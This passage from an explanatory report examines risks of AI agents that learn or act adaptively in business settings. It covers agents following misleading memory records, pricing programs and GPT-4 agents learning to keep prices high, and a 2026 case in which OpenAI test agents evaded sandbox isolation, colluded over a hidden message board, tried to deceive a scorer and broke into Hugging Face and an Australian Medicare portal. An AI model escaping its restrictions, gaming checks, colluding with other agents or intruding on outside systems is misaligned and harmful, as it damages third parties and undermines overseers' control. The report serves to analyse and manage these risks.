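A later report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar conclusion about newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It found that agents still exploited misleading rewards and reused unsafe tools at "non-negligible levels", and that reminders and restrictions in the prompt gave "only superficial protection". The two research teams overlap, so this is a follow-up and not an independent replication.

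In the same report, Liu and colleagues describe a more encouraging result from monitoring OpenClaw, an AI agent, as it interacted on Moltbook, an online community of agents. They cautiously concluded that these interactions may not make agents less safe. Learning from experience therefore doesn't necessarily damage an agent's safeguards, and the effect may depend on what the agent reads and how its software uses that material.

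Shao and colleagues recommend further controls for businesses that use such agents. They include:

- a permanent log of every change the agent makes to itself;
- saved versions, with a tested way to return to a safe one;
- safety tests of changed parts before the agent uses them;
- human approval for actions with serious consequences.

The researchers present these precautions as necessary but not sufficient, and they did not measure how much each would help. Restoring an earlier version of the memory should work well in principle, because the models made no harmful choices without the misleading records. But the business would have to know when the bad record entered the memory. Otherwise, it might restore a version that already contained the mistake, or go back too far and lose months of useful experience.

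A fixed rule outside the agent is better protection where the policy is precise. If the payment system checks the delivery date and rejects every claim after 30 days, good reviews cannot change that limit. The agent would still have to make other judgments, such as whether a photograph shows damage from delivery or ordinary wear, and its memory could make it too generous in those cases.

### What the rates can't tell a business

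The average of 71.8 per cent measures how often models followed misleading records once they had them. It does not measure how often an agent with memory would mishandle ordinary requests, because each of the 40 cases contained records that made the wrong action look successful, and there were no matching cases in which memory should have helped.

The risk in use also depends on how often such records reach the prompt, as with the hazards in the rebuilt incidents. If 2 per cent of the shop's requests brought up misleading records, the 71.8 per cent rate would mean harm in about 1.4 per cent of requests, or about 29 a day out of 2,000. The 2 per cent is invented, and the experiments give no realistic figure. The share of requests that bring up misleading records could also rise over time, as in the simulation, because each undeserved refund with a good rating adds another such record.

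The AI judge is another source of uncertainty, particularly because Gemini 2.5 Pro judged its own responses as well as those of other models. It doesn't seem to have favoured itself, since it received the worst result, but it might still have misjudged what counts as inappropriate. The cases also come from researchers rather than a company's files, and some are easier to judge than real disputes. For example, most people would agree that deep breathing doesn't treat a gunshot wound, but they might disagree about whether to refund a loyal customer whose claim is two days late.

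Vendors have also released newer models since the experiments. The 2026 follow-up suggests that the next generation still had the problem, but the 2025 percentages may not apply to agents on sale today. A business could estimate its own risk by running the same comparison on its own requests, with and without the agent's memory, and having staff judge the differences.

### The case for learning

A tool that never learns repeats its mistakes until someone corrects it. If the shop's frozen classifier wrongly rejects 1 per cent of 2,000 requests a day, it turns away 20 customers with valid claims daily. Those customers have good reason to complain, and an agent that learns from their ratings might correct the mistake without a new release.

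Ratings are much less useful for finding refunds that the shop shouldn't have paid, because the customers who received them are happy. An agent that learns only from ratings will therefore receive feedback on its wrongful refusals but not its wrongful payments, and will gradually grant refunds more readily. The shop could correct this by having staff check a random sample of the refunds and adding their verdicts to the agent's memory.

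A system that fails to adapt can cause losses when its surroundings change. Știrile ProTV repeats another story from the CNBC report, told by John Bruggeman, the head of information security at the technology company CBTS. A drinks manufacturer introduced holiday labels that its AI system didn't recognise. The system treated them as a sign of an error and kept ordering more production, which left the company with hundreds of thousands of extra units. If the system had learned the new labels from the first correction, they would no longer have triggered extra orders, though a simple limit on production might also have prevented the loss. This story is as poorly documented as the one about refunds.

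Fraud is probably the strongest argument for agents that learn, because thieves adapt too. Once a thief finds a false claim that a static program accepts, the same claim will work until someone changes the program, and other thieves may copy it. IBM promotes fraud-detection agents that can change their workflows "as threats evolve", but this is a vendor's description, not a measurement of how much fraud the agents prevent.

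The misevolution experiments tested whether agents became less safe. They didn't measure how many valid claims or new frauds the agents learned to recognise, so they don't show how large these benefits are either. Developers add memory because it can improve an agent's work, so a business that removes it may lose some of that improvement.

### When each risk is larger

The choice depends on how quickly a business would correct a static tool and how quickly it would notice that an agent had learned something wrong. Suppose the shop meets *n* new kinds of fraud a year, each of which costs *L* dollars a day until its software can stop it. Staff need *D* days to update a static tool, while an agent learns to stop the fraud in *d* days. The agent also learns *m* wrong lessons a year, and each costs *K* dollars a day for *T* days. Learning saves money if

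*nL*(*D* − *d*) > *mKT*

Suppose a shop faces six new frauds a year, each costing $2,000 a day until its software is adapted. An agent that adapts in 4 days, instead of the 14 needed for a static tool, would save $120,000 a year. But if the agent also learned two wrong lessons, each costing $2,000 a day for 30 days, they would cancel this saving. If the shop noticed them within 10 days, they would cost $40,000, and the agent would still save $80,000. This is why it matters to monitor what an agent does after it has learned.

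Customer ratings won't reveal that the agent has become too generous with refunds, since generosity raises them. The shop could track the number of refunds instead. According to Știrile ProTV, Noe Ramos, who runs AI operations at the software company Agiloft, recommends supervising trends and looking for anomalies instead of checking every output. If the shop normally approves 30 per cent of 2,000 daily requests, the number of approvals would vary by chance by about 20 from day to day (one standard deviation). A sudden rise to 35 per cent would add 100 approvals and should be obvious immediately. A small business with 20 requests a day would need longer to detect the same change, and a slow increase could look like a seasonal trend.

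The shop could also hold back the agent's new lessons until staff have tested them. The agent would then change in steps that someone can inspect, much like a static tool with frequent releases. If this delayed each useful lesson by three days, the saving in the example would fall from $120,000 to $84,000. If the review caught one of the two wrong lessons, and the other still lasted 30 days, the loss would fall from $120,000 to $60,000. The shop would be $24,000 better off than with the static tool, instead of breaking even.

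Learning from customer feedback is riskiest when the customer giving it also benefits from the decision, as with refunds, discounts and compensation. Dishonest customers could exploit this by leaving good reviews after each undeserved payment. A static tool is usually safer for such decisions, provided the policy rarely changes and staff can update the tool when it does.

A static tool is more dangerous than a learning one when fraudsters or customers change their behaviour faster than staff can update it. Learning is also safer if the feedback comes from actual losses, such as payments the shop later confirmed as fraudulent, although that feedback may arrive weeks after the decision. The same shop could therefore use a learning system to flag suspicious claims for its staff, while fixed rules decide who is entitled to a refund.

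## Pricing systems that learn from one another

If two shops each tell a pricing program to earn as much profit as possible, their customers can end up paying more than if the shops had competed. Each program only has to learn how the other responds to its prices, which can happen without a fault, a bad instruction or any messages between them. A business whose prices have gradually risen this way sees only better profits, whereas Knight Capital's staff could see a huge unwanted position building up within minutes.

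### A fixed rule and a program that learns

Suppose two shops sell the same blender, which each buys for $80. Each charges $120 and sells 50 a week, for a weekly profit of $2,000. If one cuts its price to $110 and the other doesn't, the cheaper shop sells 80 and earns $2,400. If both charge $110, each sells 55 and earns $1,650.

A simple static tool would follow the rule "match the lowest rival". If it checks prices every hour, a rival that cuts its price gets one hour of extra sales, worth about $2, before its weekly profit falls to $1,650. The rival's manager therefore has good reason to stay at $120. A fixed rule can keep prices high too, but somebody chose it, and anyone who reads it can predict its response to a price cut.

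A program that learns by trial and reward starts without such a rule. It tries different prices, records the profit from each and gradually favours the most profitable ones. If a rival's program responds to price cuts, the first program may learn that cutting prices is unprofitable, while the rival's program learns from the first one's prices. A tester who ran either program against a rival with fixed prices would not see this interaction.

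### The simulation of 2020

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that quite simple programs can learn to keep prices high. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table with a score for every action in every situation. Each program could choose from 15 prices and remembered only the last price of each seller. With two sellers, each table covered 225 situations and held 3,375 scores.

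When a program charges price *a* in situation *s* and earns profit *π*, it updates the score:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − *α*) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*π* + *δ* max<sub>*a*′</sub> *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *α* is the weight of new experience, *s*′ is the situation that follows, and *δ* is the value of next period's profit relative to this period's, set at 0.95. The last term is the best score available in the new situation. It allows the program to learn that a price cut may earn more now but less later. The programs chose prices at random at first, then did so less and less often.

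Each unit cost the sellers 1. The competitive price was about 1.47, the level at which neither seller could earn more in a single period by changing its price alone. A single owner of both firms would have charged the monopoly price, about 1.92. Across 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings, the programs nearly always ended above the competitive price but rarely reached the monopoly price. In one representative set of sessions, when both programs settled on the same price, it was most often 1.78, about 21 per cent above the competitive price.

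The researchers measured the result by profit:

Δ = (*π̄* − *π*<sup>N</sup>) / (*π*<sup>M</sup> − *π*<sup>N</sup>)

where *π̄* is a seller's average profit after learning, *π*<sup>N</sup> its profit under competition and *π*<sup>M</sup> its profit under monopoly. With two sellers, Δ was between 70 and 90 per cent, depending on the settings. In the representative case it was 85 per cent, and it fell to 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four.

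### How the programs punished price cuts

High prices alone don't prove collusion, which economists usually define as sellers keeping prices high by rewarding restraint and punishing price cuts. Programs may charge too much because they have failed to learn properly. Calvano and colleagues suspect that this happened in a 2008 simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, where short-sighted programs without memory restricted output even more than programs that could remember and punish.

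To distinguish collusion from failed learning, the researchers waited until their pricing programs had settled, then forced one to cut its price for a single period. If both had been charging 1.78, the other program responded by cutting its price by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54. Both then raised their prices again, and in most cases the punishment was over within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the first program's long-run profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

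The programs also priced almost competitively when punishment could not work. Without memory, they earned little more than competitive profits. When *δ* was only 0.35, so that future profits counted for little, Δ fell to 16 per cent, and the coarse price grid could account for up to 12 of those points. In the representative case, each program earned only about 0.2 per cent less than it would have with the best possible response to its rival. Failed learning is therefore a poor explanation for these results, even if it explains some earlier ones.

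A more serious objection is that the programs learn slowly. With mid-range settings, they took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, which would be about eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. The researchers reply that profits started to rise long before the programs settled, and that a business could train its program in a simulation before using it.

Such training helps only partly, because each program learns to coordinate with a particular partner. When the researchers gave trained programs new partners, Δ dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, but this could still take months if the programs set a price every five minutes.

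### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect in a real market, German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Germany collects and publishes stations' prices, so the software could follow rivals closely and the researchers had detailed data.

No public record shows which stations bought the software. Two of the researchers explain how they inferred it in a shorter article with the same title, Clark and Ershov's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023). For each station, they looked for abrupt changes in four measures:

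- how many times a day it changed its price;
- how quickly it responded to rivals;
- how it responded to changes in the price of crude oil;
- how it responded to local weather.

A station counted as an adopter if its sharpest breaks in at least two measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when vendors were advertising the software.

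Stations that adopted the software might have earned more anyway, for example because ambitious managers buy new software. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since headquarters may help pay for the software. This should remove much of the influence of local managers and conditions.

Adopting pricing software raised fuel stations' margins by about 15 per cent on average, but not at stations without local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it, and then by almost 40 per cent. Software that only predicted demand better should have helped isolated stations too, so the pattern suggests that competition weakened. Where all stations had adopted the software, they also became more likely to cut prices immediately after a rival did, but no more likely to follow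 a price increase.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An earlier working paper by Assad estimated an average increase of 9 per cent, and of 28 per cent in two-station markets where both stations adopted algorithmic pricing.

The study also can't show that separate programs learned to coordinate. Clark and Ershov could not observe whether neighbouring stations used the same software, and Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations bought theirs from one vendor, a2i Systems. If one vendor's program set all the prices in a town, the higher margins might come from the stations sharing it. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence that any software firm or petrol brand behaved anticompetitively.

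### Language-model pricing agents

Language models weaken the objection about slow learning, because developers have already trained them on vast amounts of text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two agents running GPT-4 in a market much like the one from 2020. Each agent received both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written in the previous period. The researchers didn't tell either agent how demand worked or that its rival was a program, and the two could communicate only through their prices.

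Both versions of the instructions made long-run profit the top priority. One added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability", and the other that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". The researchers ran each version 21 times for 300 periods. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were clearly higher with the first, which brought profits close to monopoly levels. A manager could write either version without thinking about rivals.

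To find out why, the researchers divided the agents' plans into 88,419 sentences. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers then returned to early points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it choose its price again. Prices rose by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered prices by about the same amount. The notes influenced the prices, but the effect is too small to explain the whole increase.

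The evidence of punishment is weaker than in the Q-learning simulation. When a rival's price was $10 lower, the agent's price in the next period was about $1 lower under the first version of the instructions and about 20 cents lower under the second. Fish and colleagues also use "collusion" in a broader sense, for high prices that learning programs reach without anyone designing them to. Customers pay the same whether or not punishment sustains the high prices, but someone who wants to prevent them needs to know what does.

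The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the results also hold with a newer model, GPT-5.2. Real agents may have more ways to coordinate than those in the paper. Fish and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs in which models used other means of communication to collude. Agents may also coordinate on more than high prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a study in which firms run by language models, each selling several products, divided the markets between them without communicating.

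### How easily the coordination breaks

Sceptics also argue that these results depend on details of the programs. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, and profits stayed high throughout, but all their programs used the same basic method. Other researchers have found that making a program explore differently, or telling it that lower prices bring more sales, can change the outcome considerably.

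In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when sellers differ. Their agents ran on the open model DeepSeek-R1. "Patient" agents had instructions to maximise profit over a long period, while "short-sighted" ones prioritised immediate profit.

| Sellers in the market | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
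| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient agent and a frozen Q-learning program | 2% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| Two patient agents on models of different sizes | 21% |

Most differences between the sellers weakened the coordination, but a difference in model size barely affected prices, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Three sellers reached higher prices than two, though they took longer. Adding a fourth or fifth seller weakened the coordination.

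The two Q-learning results come close to directly comparing an adaptive rival with a static one, the frozen program. Prices were lower with the frozen program, but neither pairing produced lasting coordination, so the difference is only weak evidence that learning on both sides matters.

The findings on mixed programs partly conflict. Fish and colleagues report that prices stayed high when firms used different pricing agents, whereas Keppo and colleagues found that mixing a language model with Q-learning prevented lasting coordination. The outcome evidently depends on how the programs differ. Delta Air Lines and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have begun to use language-model pricing tools, but there is still no large body of field data to settle the question.

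*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the comparison of the two instructions with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a similar but less extreme effect. A warning in the prompt lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Subtracting expected damages from the agents' payoffs brought prices close to that level, and adding a seller that entered at random had the strongest effect. This fits the 2020 simulation, where random entry and exit disrupted coordination more than any other change the researchers tried. Garra calls the evidence preliminary.

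### RealPage and the shared tool

Competitors can also end up with similar prices because they use the same tool. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department and eight states sued it in August 2024, and later added several large property managers. According to Mondaq's *DOJ’s Proposed Settlement With Property Manager Targets Algorithmic Pricing Coordination*, the plaintiffs allege that competing landlords supplied confidential data, such as signed rents, discounts and occupancy rates, which the software used to recommend rents to all of them. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with the vendor as the hub and its customers as the spokes. Fisher (2025) lists similar claims about hotels and health-insurance payments.

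A fixed formula could cause this kind of harm too, for example by averaging rivals' confidential rents and adding 2 per cent. One of RealPage's products is called AI Revenue Management and may well learn from data, but the allegation would be the same if its formula never changed. The remedy is also easier to specify than for programs that learn to coordinate, because a court can forbid the software to use certain data, while those programs may need only the prices that every customer can see.

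Economists disagree about whether sharing such data raises prices. Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal (2026), in *Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing*, conclude from a theoretical model that sharing harms consumers more when one outside firm designs the algorithm for all competitors than when each designs its own. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over*, argue that sharing occupancy data can intensify competition, because firms then compete under actual market conditions instead of average ones.

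The litigation has already been expensive for the landlords. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements of nearly $360 million with renters (Strupp, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, 2026). One landlord, Greystar, agreed to pay $50 million of this, plus $7 million to nine states, according to Mondaq's *2025 Antitrust Round-Up*.

RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 without admitting liability. The settlement bars it from marketing algorithms that use competitors' sensitive data if the data is less than a year old or relates to active leases, and a court-appointed monitor supervises compliance. A judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026).

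Koenig (2026) reports in *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims* that New Jersey's case against RealPage and most of the landlords it sued can go ahead because the state alleges that the landlords largely left their pricing decisions to RealPage. Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge cancelled the March 2027 trial date in the District of Columbia's separate lawsuit.

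### What US law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts have not settled whether businesses make such an agreement merely by using the same pricing tool. Crowell's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision* describes a split between two federal appeals courts, the Third and Ninth Circuits, which grew in summer 2026 when the Third Circuit revived claims against casino-hotels in Atlantic City. The Justice Department maintains that it needs no evidence of direct communication between competitors.

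Some states have also passed laws on algorithmic pricing. In October 2025, California enacted a ban on using a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. New York and Connecticut have passed laws as well, and in 2026 New Jersey passed one on algorithmic rent-setting and another on surveillance pricing.

Learned coordination is harder to prosecute because there may be no agreement. Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that a business that adopts pricing software on its own would not break the competition laws of most jurisdictions, even if the software learned to keep prices high. The RealPage cases don't change this, since they concern a common vendor and confidential data. But a business can't assume that ignorance will protect it. Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance," as quoted by Fish and colleagues.

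Some economists therefore think authorities should examine the pricing programs themselves. Calvano and colleagues suggest that investigators could demand a program and test it in a simulated market, which they could never do with a human manager. Investigators could read a fixed rule such as "match the lowest rival" to see what it does. But a language-model agent's instructions might reveal very little, as the two harmless-looking versions show, so they would have to observe how the agent behaves.

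A business could run a similar test on its own program by simulating a rival's price cut and watching the response. This would be only a rough guide, because the Q-learning programs coordinated with particular partners, and a business would rarely have access to its rivals' software. The business could also compare its margins with its costs over time, and investigate if margins rose soon after its competitors adopted pricing software.

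## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

The pricing agents could influence one another only through their prices. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had tried to keep separate found a way to send each other messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills at the time, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

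### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can break into software. Each task names a weakness in a program, and the agent has to use it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI ran the test in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. To measure the models' full ability, it left out some of the safeguards that its public products have.

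Some of the tasks were impossible because the named weakness didn't allow a break-in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 (22 per cent) that none of the company's models had ever solved. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software through a service on OpenAI's network. Agents that were stuck used this service to leave messages for other agents, and later to reach the internet.

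The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two researchers to OpenAI, along with one from the research group Redwood Research. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and that the roughly 1,200 on the message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. The agents assigned each other work, and some gave up their chance of finishing their own task to collect information for the others.

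Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. They spent most of their joint effort finding ways to deceive the scorer, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for ready-made answers as a motive.

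Either way, the attack could not have improved the agents' scores. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent got its flag, so they could have passed with the flags they already had.

### What the agents reached

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them with the other agents. Over the next three days, agents used these credentials together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to get further in. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of servers. An internal research model, which OpenAI had not intended to release, drove most of the attack. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and one copied a small amount of private data into a public dataset.

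Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Three days later, it announced that an autonomous agent had broken in, but it did not know whose agent it was. The company had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face still had to investigate the intrusion and replace stolen credentials, as it would have after a deliberate attack.

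### The warnings OpenAI missed

The agents had been getting round OpenAI's restrictions for two months before they reached Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet | An internal team noticed some of this activity |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the software service and probed the network | Staff investigated an alert, but advised that the test could continue |
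| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff took it offline, blocked the weaknesses they had found and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Built a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI didn't detect the breach |
| 19 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led staff to stop the test, and the next day they connected the agents with Hugging Face |

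The response in June is the hardest to defend, because staff had already traced the activity to ExploitGym and knew that agents were using the service as a message board. But the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand how significant the board was. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

Knight Capital's staff also missed warnings, so poor supervision is not unique to agents. But a delayed response may do more harm with agents. Power Peg only repeated the same action, while OpenAI's agents used the extra weeks to find new ways around the restrictions.

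OpenAI has monitors that read a model's reasoning, the text it generates before it acts, but they weren't running on this test. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring for the investigation after it knew what to look for.

After linking its agents to the breach, OpenAI told Hugging Face and made the matter public on 21 July. It disabled ExploitGym and, by 25 July, had stopped all use of the research model and models derived from it. It now requires monitoring the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when they use tools in training or tests.

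### Agents that recognised the boundary

In their reasoning, the agents often described the attack as outside their task. One wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized", but continued because the attack might help it reach its goal. Another wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. When another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, the paused agent treated the post as permission.

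That exchange shows a weakness in relying on confirmation. Confirmation worked well in Wang and colleagues' tests, where a simulated user with authority over the task gave the approval. If an agent accepts approval from any other agent, confirmation adds a step without adding protection.

Some agents refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical", and others tried to stop the transfer of private data. They seem to have been a minority among the agents already on the board. METR examined 533 agents that had been there for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90 per cent soon joined it. This figure doesn't show how agents in general would behave, because most agents in the test never used the board, and many of those that did were already looking for ways to cheat.

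OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation, which excluded the early incidents in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also found that agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, although the examples they saw were only small tests. The general course of events is well supported because OpenAI and Hugging Face independently found the same stolen credentials. It is less certain how often agents took particular actions, and especially why they did so.

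### What a static scanner would have done

Security teams have long used vulnerability scanners, static programs that check systems for known weaknesses. A scanner given one of the impossible tasks would have run its checks, found nothing that worked and reported a failure. If a check had needed the internet, it would have returned an error. Even with the same access to the software service as the agents, the scanner would have used that access only to install software.

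Static programs can also break into other people's computers. A computer worm, for example, spreads from machine to machine, but it follows fixed code for breaking in that somebody had to write. OpenAI's agents worked out their route as they went, using exposed passwords and unknown flaws, so no tester could have read it beforehand.

The same persistence is useful when the agents stay within bounds. They found weaknesses in JFrog's software service that the developer hadn't known about. A scanner that looks only for known weaknesses would probably have missed them. OpenAI worked with JFrog to check the repairs.

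The agents were adaptive as well as goal-seeking. They used the message board as a shared memory, so an agent could start from what others had discovered. OpenAI erased the first board when it rebuilt the service in early July, but agents had created another by 8 July. The company had trained the research model while agents could still use the first board and the internet. It later found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had reinforced the cheating. OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to the breach. If it did, erasing the messages could not have solved the problem, because training had changed the model itself.

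### The Medicare portal

The agents' task in ExploitGym was to hack, so attacking another company was a smaller departure from their assigned work than it would be for an agent that processes refunds. An incident in Australia is a better guide to agents that do ordinary work.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities couldn't get the public statistics it was looking for in the normal way. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’*, the agent then found a weakness in the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and used it to open internal files. The AI Incident Database adds that it got past repeated access blocks and wrote files to an internal server. Officials knew of no access to anyone's personal Medicare information.

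The task had nothing to do with cybersecurity, but the agent wasn't one a customer was using. TechRadar calls it experimental and reports that OpenAI's models had used several Australian government services during training and evaluation. In another of these cases, a model researching wildfire statistics used specially written queries to infer details of a database that New South Wales hadn't meant to publish.

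A static program for collecting statistics would have requested the page, received a refusal and recorded an error. The researcher would not have obtained a figure for skin medicines, but there would have been no breach for Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, to investigate.

OpenAI says it learned of the access in August. It told Services Australia on 10 September, twelve weeks after the date in the AI Incident Database. The government made the incident public later that month. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

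### More than 100 notices

The Hugging Face breach led OpenAI to review what its agents had done elsewhere. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data and expected the review to take months, according to CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*.

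A notice doesn't necessarily mean a serious break-in. OpenAI said that in some cases models had used internet access in unintended ways or had lacked the ideal restrictions, and that it still considered Hugging Face the most severe case. But agents can be a nuisance without stealing anything. Researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Fortune reports that when moderators began to delete the pages, one agent posted a workaround for the others on a backup page. OpenAI didn't disclose the episode until the researchers published their findings.

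On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition law. The complaint cites at least 80 incidents and alleges that OpenAI knew of the dangers but didn't isolate its experimental systems well enough, according to Inc. Russia. OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and argues that the suit singles it out for a risk that all large developers face. It has also agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

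Australia's government has accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review that followed the Medicare incident. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí* reports that AI companies will have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents immediately, and that a new regulator will be able to impose penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Until then, the companies decide whether to disclose such incidents.

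Anthropic, Meta and Google also reported incidents during tests of their models in 2026, but traced them to misconfigured tests. An agent given a real company's address by mistake can do harm while following its instructions, and a static scanner given the same address would probe the same company. The Hugging Face breach was a different kind of failure because the agents had the right targets and went looking for others.

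### How far this applies to ordinary businesses

Few businesses would recreate the conditions of the breach. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on shared infrastructure, told them to hack, gave them a very long time to reason and removed safeguards that its customers normally have. It calls the result an "outlier scenario". In a test OpenAI designed after the breach, running the model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions reduced its tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

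That is a large reduction, although the figure comes from OpenAI and applies to one kind of task. It would also be less reassuring with very many agents. One percent of 700 agents is seven, and a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the other agents.

A typical company agent also has less skill and fewer tools. An agent that can only look up orders and pay refunds has no obvious way into a government server. If it strayed from its task, it would do something like the split refund, which could cost the shop money but wouldn't make the news.

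Impossible tasks are common in business, because files go missing, passwords expire and suppliers' websites go down. OpenAI's earliest example, from 8 May, began with a spreadsheet that linked to documents the agent couldn't open. The agent tried to break into the software service to get internet access, and failed. At PocketOS, a commercial agent also looked for another way in when it was blocked, and agents went beyond their scope in some of the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt. Agents therefore look for other routes outside hacking tests too, even if the ability to break into a well-defended company is still confined to those tests.

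Whether a business should accept that tendency depends on how often its agent gets stuck and what it does then. Suppose the refund shop handles 730,000 requests a year and 1 per cent of them are blocked. A static tool would pass all 7,300 to staff, at a cost of, say, $5 each. An agent that properly resolved 80 per cent of them would save $29,200 a year. If it also took an unauthorised route in one blocked request out of 1,000, that would happen about seven times a year. An average cost of $4,000 per case would then wipe out the saving. A $60 refund would cost far less than that, but one intrusion into a courier's computer system could cost many times more.

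The courier might bear much of that cost. Hugging Face, Services Australia and the wiki's moderators all had to deal with agents they hadn't chosen to use. Calculating the shop's exposure from its own refunds leaves out such losses. If its agent could reach other companies' systems, the shop would have to add possible compensation, legal costs and the loss of a supplier that no longer trusted it.

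## How medical-device, banking and EU rules treat software that changes

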